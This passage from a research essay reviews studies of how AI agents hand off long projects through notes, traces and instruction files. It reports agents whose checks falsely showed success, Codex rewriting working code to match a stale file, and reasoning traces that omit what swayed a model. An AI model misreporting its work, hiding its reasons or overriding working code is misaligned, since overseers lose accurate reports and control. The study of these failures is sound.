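In 61 of the 181 cases, Qwen had already fixed the bug when KC and Budathoki interrupted it, so the successor only had to leave the fix alone. Devstral solved 17 more tasks with summary notes than with the repository only, and 13 of those 17 were already solved at the handoff. It lost 14 of the 61 working fixes without notes and one with them.

Notes helped much less with finishing incomplete work. Of the 110 takeovers where the bug still needed fixing, Qwen solved 26 with the repository only and 31 with summary notes. Devstral went from 15 to 18, and Gemma fell from 19 to 17. Even with the best kind of handoff, no successor solved more than 28% of these takeovers. Qwen would also have failed some of the tasks without an interruption, so the handoff doesn't explain all of the failures.

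The timing of the interruption mattered too. After the first change to the code, there was little to pass on, and Qwen solved just one more of the 75 tasks with the full trace than with the repository only. At the 31 points after a failed test and an attempted fix, Qwen solved 11 tasks with the repository only, 14 with either kind of notes and 15 with the full trace. Devstral solved 6 with the repository only and 12 with the trace or the summary. These are small numbers, and Gemma again did slightly worse with the summary, but the pattern makes sense because a successor can't learn about a failed test from looking at the code.

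All three successors had their highest solved rate with the full trace, probably because nobody had to decide in advance what to leave out. KC and Budathoki found that notes were sometimes broadly right but omitted the exact test command or warning that the successor needed. In one case, only the successor with the full trace solved the task. In another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its own partial fix. Those details were presumably hard to find in the full trace.

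The trace also makes the first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for the notes. It still halved the total amount Qwen read, because the successor had less to look up afterwards. Passing on the trace works for a task of a few hours, but a trace of several months' research wouldn't fit in any context window, so a long project has to depend on notes, possibly supplemented by a searchable log.

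The experiment is much easier than the situation discussed in the reply to Patel. Each successor had the original bug report, so the notes never had to convey the goal, and hidden tests determined whether the work was correct. Each task also had only one handoff, so the results don't show whether small losses build up over hundreds of handoffs. A research handoff would have to explain why an idea still looks promising after two ambiguous results, which SWE-bench doesn't require.

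### Stronger models

Two later studies used more capable models. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, 739 invented tasks to continue. Each task checks 8 to 17 requirements. In one task, a user has chosen a plan and then changes the region, so the successor should update the region and keep the plan. In another, the predecessor has already changed the address on an order, and the successor shouldn't change it again.

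Li and colleagues compared structured notes with an equally long piece of the recent transcript and with the complete history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks with the recent transcript, 52.1% with the notes and 57.9% with the full history. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 41.1%, 50.2% and 52.1%. The notes therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the recent transcript and the full history for GPT-5.4, and about four-fifths of it for Sonnet 5.

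Those fractions are the most direct answer so far to how much a handoff passes on, but they come from short, artificial tasks that Li and colleagues chose because they required the earlier history. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote all the notes, and a better writer might have done better. But note quality isn't the only problem, since both models missed at least one requirement in more than 40% of tasks even with the complete history.

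Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested what happens when the predecessor and successor differ in ability. They used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and switched between a cheap model and a stronger one partway through. The successor always got the edited code, with or without an account of how it came about. On the tasks where a switch took place, the pass rates were:

| Takeover | Full trace | Predecessor's summary | Code only | Stronger model working alone |
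|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 85.8% |

The weaker model did better when it took over with an account of the stronger model's work. The weaker model's account didn't help the stronger model, and in the GPT pair, Luna's summary lowered Sol's solve rate by about 11 percentage points compared with no summary. In the Claude pair, Opus solved more tasks when it started from scratch than when it continued from Haiku's full trace. Starting over also cost less, at $0.90 per task instead of $1.61.

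Ganz and colleagues didn't test a handoff between two instances of the same model, which is the normal case on a project staffed by copies. But a year-long project will probably outlive the model that started it, and a stronger model will then be working from a weaker one's notes. Ganz and colleagues' results suggest that the new model could inherit its predecessor's mistakes along with those notes, whereas *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats inheriting old notes purely as a benefit. Prabaker similarly found, within a single project, that a testing agent did better without seeing the builder's reasoning, which could pass on the builder's misplaced confidence.

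Starting again is an easy remedy when the task takes an hour. A research project loses more by discarding its old files, because they hold the results of experiments that may have been expensive to run. A new model could keep those results and reconsider the old model's conclusions, but only if earlier instances had recorded results and conclusions separately.

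## How much of each session goes on catching up?

Even an accurate handoff takes up part of the successor's session, because the successor has to read it before doing anything else. In a 2018 experiment with human programmers, run by the research organisation Ought, the reading sometimes took the whole session.

### The relay experiment

Ought tested whether people could solve a hard problem by each doing a small part of it. Players worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually need a computer program to solve. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a shared code editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over.

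Between September and November, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them (an average of 72 minutes each), and solved four. Ought thought one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem.

One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took all ten minutes. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

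The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed. The failure was probably caused by a mistake in a single line of code, which was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to check, in ten minutes, a long program that somebody else had written.

The organisers warned that they hadn't made a controlled comparison with people working alone. Fifteen of the 40 problems never had more than five players, and people might get better at dividing the work with practice. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

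An AI instance can read ten pages of notes in seconds. They come to perhaps 7,000 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token context window. But a research project that lasts for months produces far more than ten pages.

### A reading budget

The relay suggests a simple budget for any worker who takes over a project:

useful work = session capacity − what the worker must read first

For Ought's players, the capacity was ten minutes. For an instance, it is mostly the size of the context window.

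*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model with a million-token context window, half of it reserved for the task. The model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, so the notes fill the other half in 50 days. From then on, every new instance uses half its window for catching up, and there is no room for new notes. At 1,000 tokens a day, the notes would take 500 days to fill that half.

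The writer made up these numbers and considers 10,000 tokens a day close to a worst case, because most notes could be short pointers to longer documents on disk. But the example has only one worker. If 100 instances work in parallel and each adds 1,000 tokens a day to notes they all read, they fill the same space in five days.

Epoch AI has estimated how many tokens a full record of someone's work would take, which helps show how much the notes would have to leave out. Screenshots are impractical at present, since two a second would fill a million-token window in about half an hour. Text is much more compact. Epoch assumes that a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

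At that rate, a million-token window holds ten days of work. The six months that a new employee supposedly needs to become worth the money would take about 18 million tokens. The notes would have to leave out 97% of that to fit into the 500,000 tokens in the example. That may be fine, since most of what people read and think at work is of no use later. An agent may also do the same work in fewer tokens than a person.

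Larger context windows would help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, Epoch reported that windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year. But several models still had windows of one to two million tokens in early 2026. Cost is part of the reason windows have not kept growing at that rate. Epoch notes that Google withheld a ten-million-token version of an earlier Gemini because it was too expensive to run.

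### Can models use a window that full?

A model may also get worse at its job before its context window is full. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Models sometimes lost large sums with plenty of room left in the window.

Those were older models, and more recent evidence is more encouraging. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a check in which padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. So the length of the text alone seems to do little harm now. But a model can pass a padding test by ignoring the padding. An instance on a long project has to find the relevant entries in several hundred thousand tokens of notes and combine them, which is harder.

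### What happens when instances keep rewriting the notes

Notes that get too long can be compressed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that each new model will do this with the notes it inherits, which might make room for another 50 days. But compressing notes means rewriting them, and the losses compound, as they did for the ten instances replaced every midnight. If each rewrite keeps 99% of the information, about 37% is left after 100 rewrites.

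Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured losses of this kind in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They told a model to make a large change to a real document, then had a fresh session reverse it. With a non-profit's accounts, for example, the model had to split the entries into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. They repeated this with 19 models and 52 kinds of document, and scored how much of the original survived, with 100 meaning all of it.

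The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 after two edits and 80.9 after 20. GPT 5.4 went from 94.3 to 71.5, and in a longer test it fell to 58.7 after 100 edits. That is a large loss, but if GPT 5.4 had kept losing 5.7% with every pair of edits, only about 5% of the document would have survived. The losses slowed, perhaps because the same few edits kept recurring and had already done whatever damage they were likely to do.

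The losses were also uneven, with about 80% coming from occasional drops of at least ten points in a single round. By the 20th edit, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one such drop. A chain of instances might therefore keep its notes almost intact for weeks and then ruin a whole section in one night. Automatically comparing each new version with the last should catch some of these failures, especially deletions, but the strongest models mostly corrupted content rather than deleting it.

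Most note-taking is easier than these edits, and almost every model could edit Python code without losses. The models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months later.

Laban's test measures whether facts survive rewriting, but rewriting can also damage the lessons that an instance draws from its work. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes, each of which involves working out a rule from a few examples. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write down lessons and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 53% of the same puzzles with its notes available. When it wrote the lessons in one go from all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

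To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues changed how GPT-5.4 was allowed to update its notes over 400 steps:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
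| Kept the full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The model tended to drop the conditions under which a lesson held. In the example handoff about unstable training, run 5 stayed stable with smaller starting weights, but it also used a newer data file. After a few rewrites, the note could easily become "smaller starting weights prevent the instability", and nobody would repeat the run with the old data.

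The table comes from a setup that forced the model to update its notes at every step. Zhang and colleagues also let stronger agents manage their notes freely. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, reached 80% with them, and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58% with them, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end, but less than before.

### Keeping everything

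An append-only record, in which instances never change old entries, avoids the repeated losses but gives instances more and more to search. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, warns that a system that only adds and retrieves entries slowly becomes "a store of historical noise".

A project can keep both a full record and a short summary. The instances add to a log on disk, and every so often one of them writes a new summary from the log rather than from the previous summary. A mistake in one summary then doesn't get into the next, which is probably why GPT-5.4's lessons did no harm when it wrote them all at once. Each new summary requires more reading as the project goes on. A year's log at Epoch's rate would be 35 million tokens, too long for any one instance to read, so several would have to summarise separate parts.

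### Notes that are out of date

An append-only log also keeps entries that are no longer true. The best evidence on what agents do with outdated notes comes from instruction files for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files describe how to build and test the project, where things are, and what conventions to follow. The harness loads them at the start of every session, so they are a simple form of shared documentation.

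Instruction files go out of date fairly often. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 356 public projects, 23% of which had instruction files that referred to code that may no longer exist. They then tested three real cases. In one, the developers had moved some tests to a new folder in July 2026, but the instruction file still gave the command for the old folder. Mehtiyev and colleagues planted bugs in the code and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them.

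The agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. That folder no longer existed, so the command in the file ran no tests. The way the agents typed the command hid the error, and their software reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of its fix tested nothing. The agents still sorted this out and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet took about two more actions per run with the outdated line than with a correct file (7.8 compared with 5.8), though this result is tentative. Another outdated line, which gave the old location of some code, did no harm because none of the tasks needed that code.

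Two extra actions add little to one session, but every later session repeats them. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the study's 732 runs, even after noticing a problem, though nobody had asked the agents to maintain the documentation. With ten instances replaced every night, one bad line that every session needs could waste about 7,300 actions a year.

The harm is greater when following the old instruction produces code that works but doesn't fit the project. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file conflicted with the existing code. For example, the file might specify one Python command for reporting messages when all the existing code used another. Xu and Wu asked Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a feature to each project.

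The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu think the cause is a security measure. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over text they read through tools, so that a malicious web page can't take control of them. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, but the agent sees the code only by opening it with a tool.

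The fix was a one-sentence instruction in the user's own settings to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report the conflict. With that instruction, 91.4% of choices followed the code, Codex stopped rewriting it, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

This works because the code was right and the file was wrong. In research, it is often harder to know which source to believe. Suppose an instance reads in a note that an evaluation scores every model too high. The evaluation's code may look normal even if the note is correct, so a rule to trust the code could lead the instance to ignore a valid warning. If the note is wrong, nothing in the code will show that either. The instance would have to run an experiment to find out whether the note is correct.

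Where the notes describe code, software can do some of the checking. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a programmer logged 118 mistakes by coding agents over six weeks, and 40.7% involved documentation that no longer matched the project. A model asked to audit the files missed about half of these problems each time. In a later test of one such mismatch, a simple automatic check on each code change caught it every time. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that warns an instance at the start of its session if the code has changed since the last update to the relevant document.

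### Notes that aren't worth reading

Correct notes can also cost more than they save. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without instruction files on 438 tasks. Model-written files raised the cost by 20 to 23% and slightly lowered the success rate, though the drop could easily be chance. On the 138 tasks from projects with developer-written files, those files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions, so they ran more tests and read more files. Many of the instruction files included a project overview, but this didn't help agents find the right code sooner.

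*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, also found no measurable effect on success, though it could have missed an effect of 10 to 15 percentage points. Khatri found that in the attempts that nearly succeeded, the agents generally lacked the skill to finish the job, and no fact in the instruction file would have helped.

In one of Khatri's three projects, the file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. There were only five tasks, so the difference may be luck. Still, it makes sense that the warning would help, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are from reading the code and would have to spend 20 minutes running them to find out.

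These results seem to conflict with the Handoff Debt experiment, where notes cut a successor's reading by about half. But those notes described what had just happened on the unfinished task, while most instruction files give a general introduction to code that the agent can read for itself. On a long project, every instance should probably read very few notes and look up the rest as needed.

Irrelevant material lowers a model's performance more over a long series of sessions than in a short test. Laban and colleagues normally gave each model some related documents that it didn't need. GPT 5.4 scored almost the same with and without them after two edits, but after 20 edits it scored 71.5 with them and 77.8 without.

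### Copying an experienced instance

A laboratory could avoid much of the catching up by starting new copies from the saved context of an instance that already knows the project. Nobody would then have to decide what to put in the notes. Giving successors the full traces in the Handoff Debt experiment was close to this, and every successor succeeded most often when it had them.

Suppose an instance with a million-token window spends 300,000 tokens learning how the code works and what the earlier experiments found. The laboratory saves its context and starts ten copies from it. Each copy has 700,000 tokens left for its own task, and the laboratory can start ten more from the same point tomorrow. For a batch of separate tasks on the same project, this seems clearly better than starting ten fresh instances with a summary.

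Starting copies from the same saved context works less well once the copies learn different things. There is no simple way to merge ten contexts into one, so each copy has to write down what it found for the others to read. The laboratory could instead continue from one copy, but if each day's work adds 100,000 tokens, that copy's context window is full after a week and it has to summarise. The laboratory could also go back to the original saved point every morning. Then the window never fills up, but the new copies need notes about everything that has happened since, and those notes get longer every day.

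Copying an instance can preserve only as much experience as fits in its context window. At Epoch's rate of 100,000 tokens a day, a million-token window holds ten days of experience and a two-million-token window holds 20, with no room left for new work. This is useful, but much less than the experience of a researcher who has been on the project for six months.

A saved context also goes out of date, because it contains the files as they were when the instance read them. If the instance had reached a false conclusion, every copy starts with it. The method also works fully only with the same weights. A newer, better model can read the old model's saved text, but it then has to interpret another model's work, which made some successors perform worse in the handoff experiments. The laboratory can keep running the old model to use its saved context, but then it misses the new model's improvements.

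## What do experienced researchers know that their documents leave out?

A saved context holds only what an instance has read or written. If a laboratory gives instances a project that a person has been running, some of what she knows won't be in any file they can open. Suppose the researcher working on unstable training leaves, and an instance inherits her whole folder. She might still know that:

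- The error in run 14 fell suddenly, which is probably a bug. The last two sudden falls came from duplicated data.
- A method that failed in March deserves another try, because the team had tuned every setting to suit the old method.
- One colleague's scores are usually too high, because he reports the best of several runs.

She could have written down all three points. She left out the first because it seemed obvious, the second because it would have taken an afternoon to explain, and the third because her colleague reads the folder too. Her feel for which results look wrong may be harder to pass on. She has looked at several hundred of these error curves, and some bother her before she can say why.

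### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for things people know but can't put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the term mixes up three kinds of knowledge:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences".
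- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but he sees no way to spell out the collective kind, at least by small steps from what we know now.

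Collins's interest in the subject began with a 1974 paper on how scientists learned to build the TEA-laser, then a new type of laser. They had to spend time with people who already knew how. Collins now thinks that much of what they learned was relational, so somebody could have written it down. But a newcomer can't tell which kind of knowledge is missing, because in either case the documents aren't enough and talking to an expert helps. So one failed written handoff doesn't show that a better one would also have failed.

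Bodily skill hardly matters for research done on computers. Most of the researcher's list is relational. The collective kind includes how many repeat runs a result needs before other researchers will believe it. A model trained on many of the field's papers and arguments probably starts with a fair amount of this, but may lack a particular laboratory's standards. Collins would object to calling this knowledge, because he thinks machines don't share our social life. A laboratory could settle the practical question by giving a model and some good researchers the same results and comparing which ones each would build on.

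People leave relational knowledge out of their documents because writing it down takes time and can cause friction with colleagues. An AI instance can write a sentence about every odd-looking curve for very little money, and it doesn't have to share an office with the colleague whose scores it says are too high. A project that instances ran from the start could therefore have much less of this kind of tacit knowledge than a human one.

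I think this reply is mostly right, but even if instances can write notes with little effort, they still have to guess what a stranger would need to know, and writing down everything makes the notes slow to read. Easier note-taking also doesn't help when instances take over a project from a person who leaves with a year of unwritten knowledge. The laboratory would have to get that knowledge from her before she left.

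### Naur's compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that even excellent documents could pass on an understanding of a large program. In his main example, group A had written a very good compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and group A's agreement to give advice.

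When group B sent over its plans, group A found that several major parts ignored features already built into the compiler and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so much had been added around it that it was no longer useful.

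Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. Someone with the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify its design, and see how best to change it. On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers keep running it. New programmers can keep it alive only by working closely with the old ones. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

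If he is right, no handoff note will be good enough. But his example is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By his own account, the features that group B missed were "discussed at length in its documentation", so the group failed to use knowledge that had been written down. An AI might do better or might make the same mistake. In *Holding A Theory*, the essayist codepoetics credits language models with an unusual ability to pick up traces of a theory in code, but also expects people who work with them to recognise the trouble group B caused.

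Naur's "strictly impossible" is also weaker than it sounds, because he goes on to say that a revival would be costly and might produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite match the code. That is a real problem, but a successor who understands a project differently from the person who started it may still finish it.

His deeper argument is that changing a program well requires noticing when a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thinks nobody can write rules for spotting this kind of resemblance, any more than for recognising a face. Yet software now recognises faces, because it learned from examples. So software can have a skill that nobody can reduce to rules, but it is still unclear whether an instance with fixed weights can acquire such a skill by reading.

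The compiler case also suggests asking an expert to comment on specific plans before she leaves, because Group A gave its best advice in response to such plans. The researcher might not think of the duplicated data if she is asked in general what a stranger should know, but she probably will if an instance shows her its plan for following up run 14. A laboratory could have instances propose the next month's experiments, let her correct them, and save every correction with its reason.

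### Patches that pass the tests

There is a modern version of group A's review in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. (A maintainer looks after a project and decides which changes to accept.)

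The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected AI fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which is closer to what Naur had in mind.

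METR doesn't take this as a basic limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the automatic tests missed things that people who knew the project could see, and a chain of instances working without such a person would have only the tests and the notes to rely on.

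### Can copies share a theory?

Naur's programmers couldn't copy what was in their heads, but a laboratory can start new copies from an AI instance's saved context. If group A had been an AI instance, group B could have started as a copy of it, with the theory intact and without anyone needing to put it into words.

This is probably the best answer to Naur, but months of experience won't fit in a context window. An instance eventually has to write a shorter record, and it can then lose tacit knowledge much as a person does. Amodei's example of a model continuing a list of house prices shows how. The instance can predict the next price without writing down a formula. If it notes only that larger houses cost more, its successor will predict much worse. Passing on the whole list would avoid this, but the instance has to realise that the list matters. The researcher's sense of which curves look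 wrong could be lost in the same way.

Copies of a model can misunderstand each other's notes, although their shared vocabulary and general knowledge should help. The writer can ask itself what it would make of a sentence, but by the end of a session it has read several hundred thousand tokens that the reader hasn't. People have a similar problem with their own old notes. Someone who writes "Use the fixed file, not the other one" knows which file that is on the day, but may have no idea a year later.

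Similar readers may also make the same mistakes. If a note is ambiguous and the model tends to pick the wrong meaning, every copy may pick it. In a team of different people, somebody is more likely to read it the other way and ask. A laboratory could measure how much copies gain from being alike by giving the same notes to a copy of the model that wrote them and to an equally capable model from another company.

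### What is context worth?

METR has also compared people who know a project with people who don't. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes a small experiment on recent issues (bug reports and requests) from METR's own code. The maintainers had fixed the issues as part of their normal work. METR then timed outside contractors on four of the same tasks, and the maintainers scored the results. A score of 1 meant they would accept the change as it stood, 0.75 that it had small flaws but was acceptable, and 0.25 that it needed changes first.

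| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Fix half of an issue that METR had split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

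The contractors took 356 minutes in total and the maintainers took 35, so knowing the project made people about ten times faster. Four tasks are too few to make that figure reliable, but the contractors took more than five times as long on every task.

The ratio may be misleading, though, because the contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes on every task, whether it took the maintainer five minutes or 20. That looks more like the time it takes to learn the project than a permanent handicap. If it is about 80 minutes, it makes a five-minute job take 17 times as long but adds only 7% to a 20-hour job. On a research project, the learning time would probably grow, because there would be more to learn every month, and much of it wouldn't be in the code.

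Some of the extra time also had nothing to do with the project. The contractors often lacked general knowledge that a model already has, and asked themselves things like "what is bootstrapping again?" (a standard statistical method). The models METR tried on the same issues, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had knowledge of the tools and methods but had trouble with the wider codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them managed to add the comments to the ten files. These models are old, and a current one would probably do much better. No contractor in the experiment had a good handoff note, so the results show what context is worth but not how much of that context a note could replace.

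The AI researcher Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's paper, argued that agents could get most of the benefit by reading what new employees read. People learn a project from chat threads, emails, plans, meetings and old terminal histories, and the agents of the time usually got none of these. He called this a "context overhang" and expected companies to close it once they had solved the problems with security and awkward file formats. Access to this material could plausibly give agents anything that somebody once said or typed, but not the colleague's inflated scores, which the researcher never mentioned to anyone. Albanie correctly predicted that AI systems would soon manage much longer tasks, but METR measures that mainly on tasks that need little context, so his explanation is still untested.

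For the same reason, METR's best-known results are weaker evidence about replacing experienced staff than people sometimes assume. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports how long a task AI systems can complete. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

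### Developers who know their own code

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI tools on a random half of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) suggests that unwritten knowledge is one reason. On average, the developers had worked on these projects for five years, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code. The slowdown also seemed worse on the kinds of task the developers already knew well.

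One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong places. Another described a line of code that existed only because of a strange case in older data. The AI had no information about that data, so it couldn't tell that the line should stay, and the developer thought this kind of background was very hard to provide as context.

A one-line comment would have protected that piece of code, but it is hard to know in advance which lines need one when a million lines may contain hundreds of similar cases. A developer could add the comment after the AI makes the mistake, which would at least stop the next instance from repeating it.

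The trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing knowledge. METR suggests this as one possible cause, alongside others such as unreliable AI output and the size of the projects. The result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed developers by 9%. METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld some tasks from the study. It thinks the real speedup is probably larger.

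So newer tools helped despite unwritten knowledge, even on projects the developers knew very well. But in both trials the developer was still there to correct the AI and tell it about the strange data, so neither trial shows how the AI would do after the developer had left.

### Fogbank

The United States once lost both the people and the records it needed to make a classified material codenamed Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s, when it began refurbishing old warheads. By then, according to Domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009), the old plant was gone and the government had to set up a new one. The agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), no longer knew how to make the material.

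The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA "had kept few records of the process". Many of the experienced staff had retired. According to the GAO, NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

Missing knowledge was only one cause of the delay. The GAO found that NNSA had seen the risk and planned for it, but hadn't carried out the plan properly. The Arms Control Association also blames an unrealistic timetable and disagreements over safety procedures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the case shows bad management, not a lack of expertise.

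In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that it had solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. So a well-funded organisation with few records and hardly any of the original experts relearned a difficult process, and lost about a year doing it. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a research team, although a year is a long time in AI research.

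Better records might not have been enough, either. Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, published an account of the recovery, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes it as saying the answer was an impurity. If the original workers never knew the impurity mattered, they couldn't have told anyone or written it down.

### Would a complete log help?

An AI laboratory can avoid this shortage of records by keeping a complete log of each session, including the reasoning the instance writes as it works. This should make what Collins calls relational knowledge much easier to recover.

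A computer can even preserve the equivalent of an unnoticed impurity. Suppose a training run stays stable only because an old software library rounds numbers in an unusual way, and nobody on the project knows this. If the laboratory has saved the exact code, data and software versions, a successor can rerun the experiment and get the same result. If updating the library later makes training unstable, the log won't contain the reason, but the successor can restore the old versions one at a time until it finds the cause. The Fogbank engineers had no saved copy of their old factory to test in this way.

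The log is less reliable as a record of why an instance made a choice, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what swayed it. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but the same omission could easily happen in research. An instance might write that it dropped an idea because of run 3, when a senior researcher's dismissive remark in an old file had tipped the decision. Its successor would then check run 3 and not know to question the remark.

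People also give wrong reasons for their decisions, so this doesn't make an AI's log worse than a researcher's notebook. Unlike with a person, the laboratory can load the context from just before the decision, delete the remark, and run the model several times to see whether it still drops the idea. This check works only while the laboratory can still run the old model, and somebody first has to suspect that particular decision among the thousands in a year-long project.

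## Can a model with fixed weights learn new ideas from notes?

Even a log of every run, remark and mistake in a project wouldn't help an instance that couldn't understand it. Patel thinks written handoffs fail for roughly this reason, and he uses learning the saxophone as an example.

In Patel's first version, from June 2025, a student makes one attempt to play. At her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. In Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, the students write the notes themselves. Each one plays for the first time, fails, adds to the notes and passes them to the next person in an endless queue. Patel doesn't believe that any text they could write would let a later student play well at the first attempt. He expects the same of many skills at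 work, and thinks AIs won't do whole jobs as well as people while they have to "just write Markdown files from session to session". (Markdown is a simple format for text files.)

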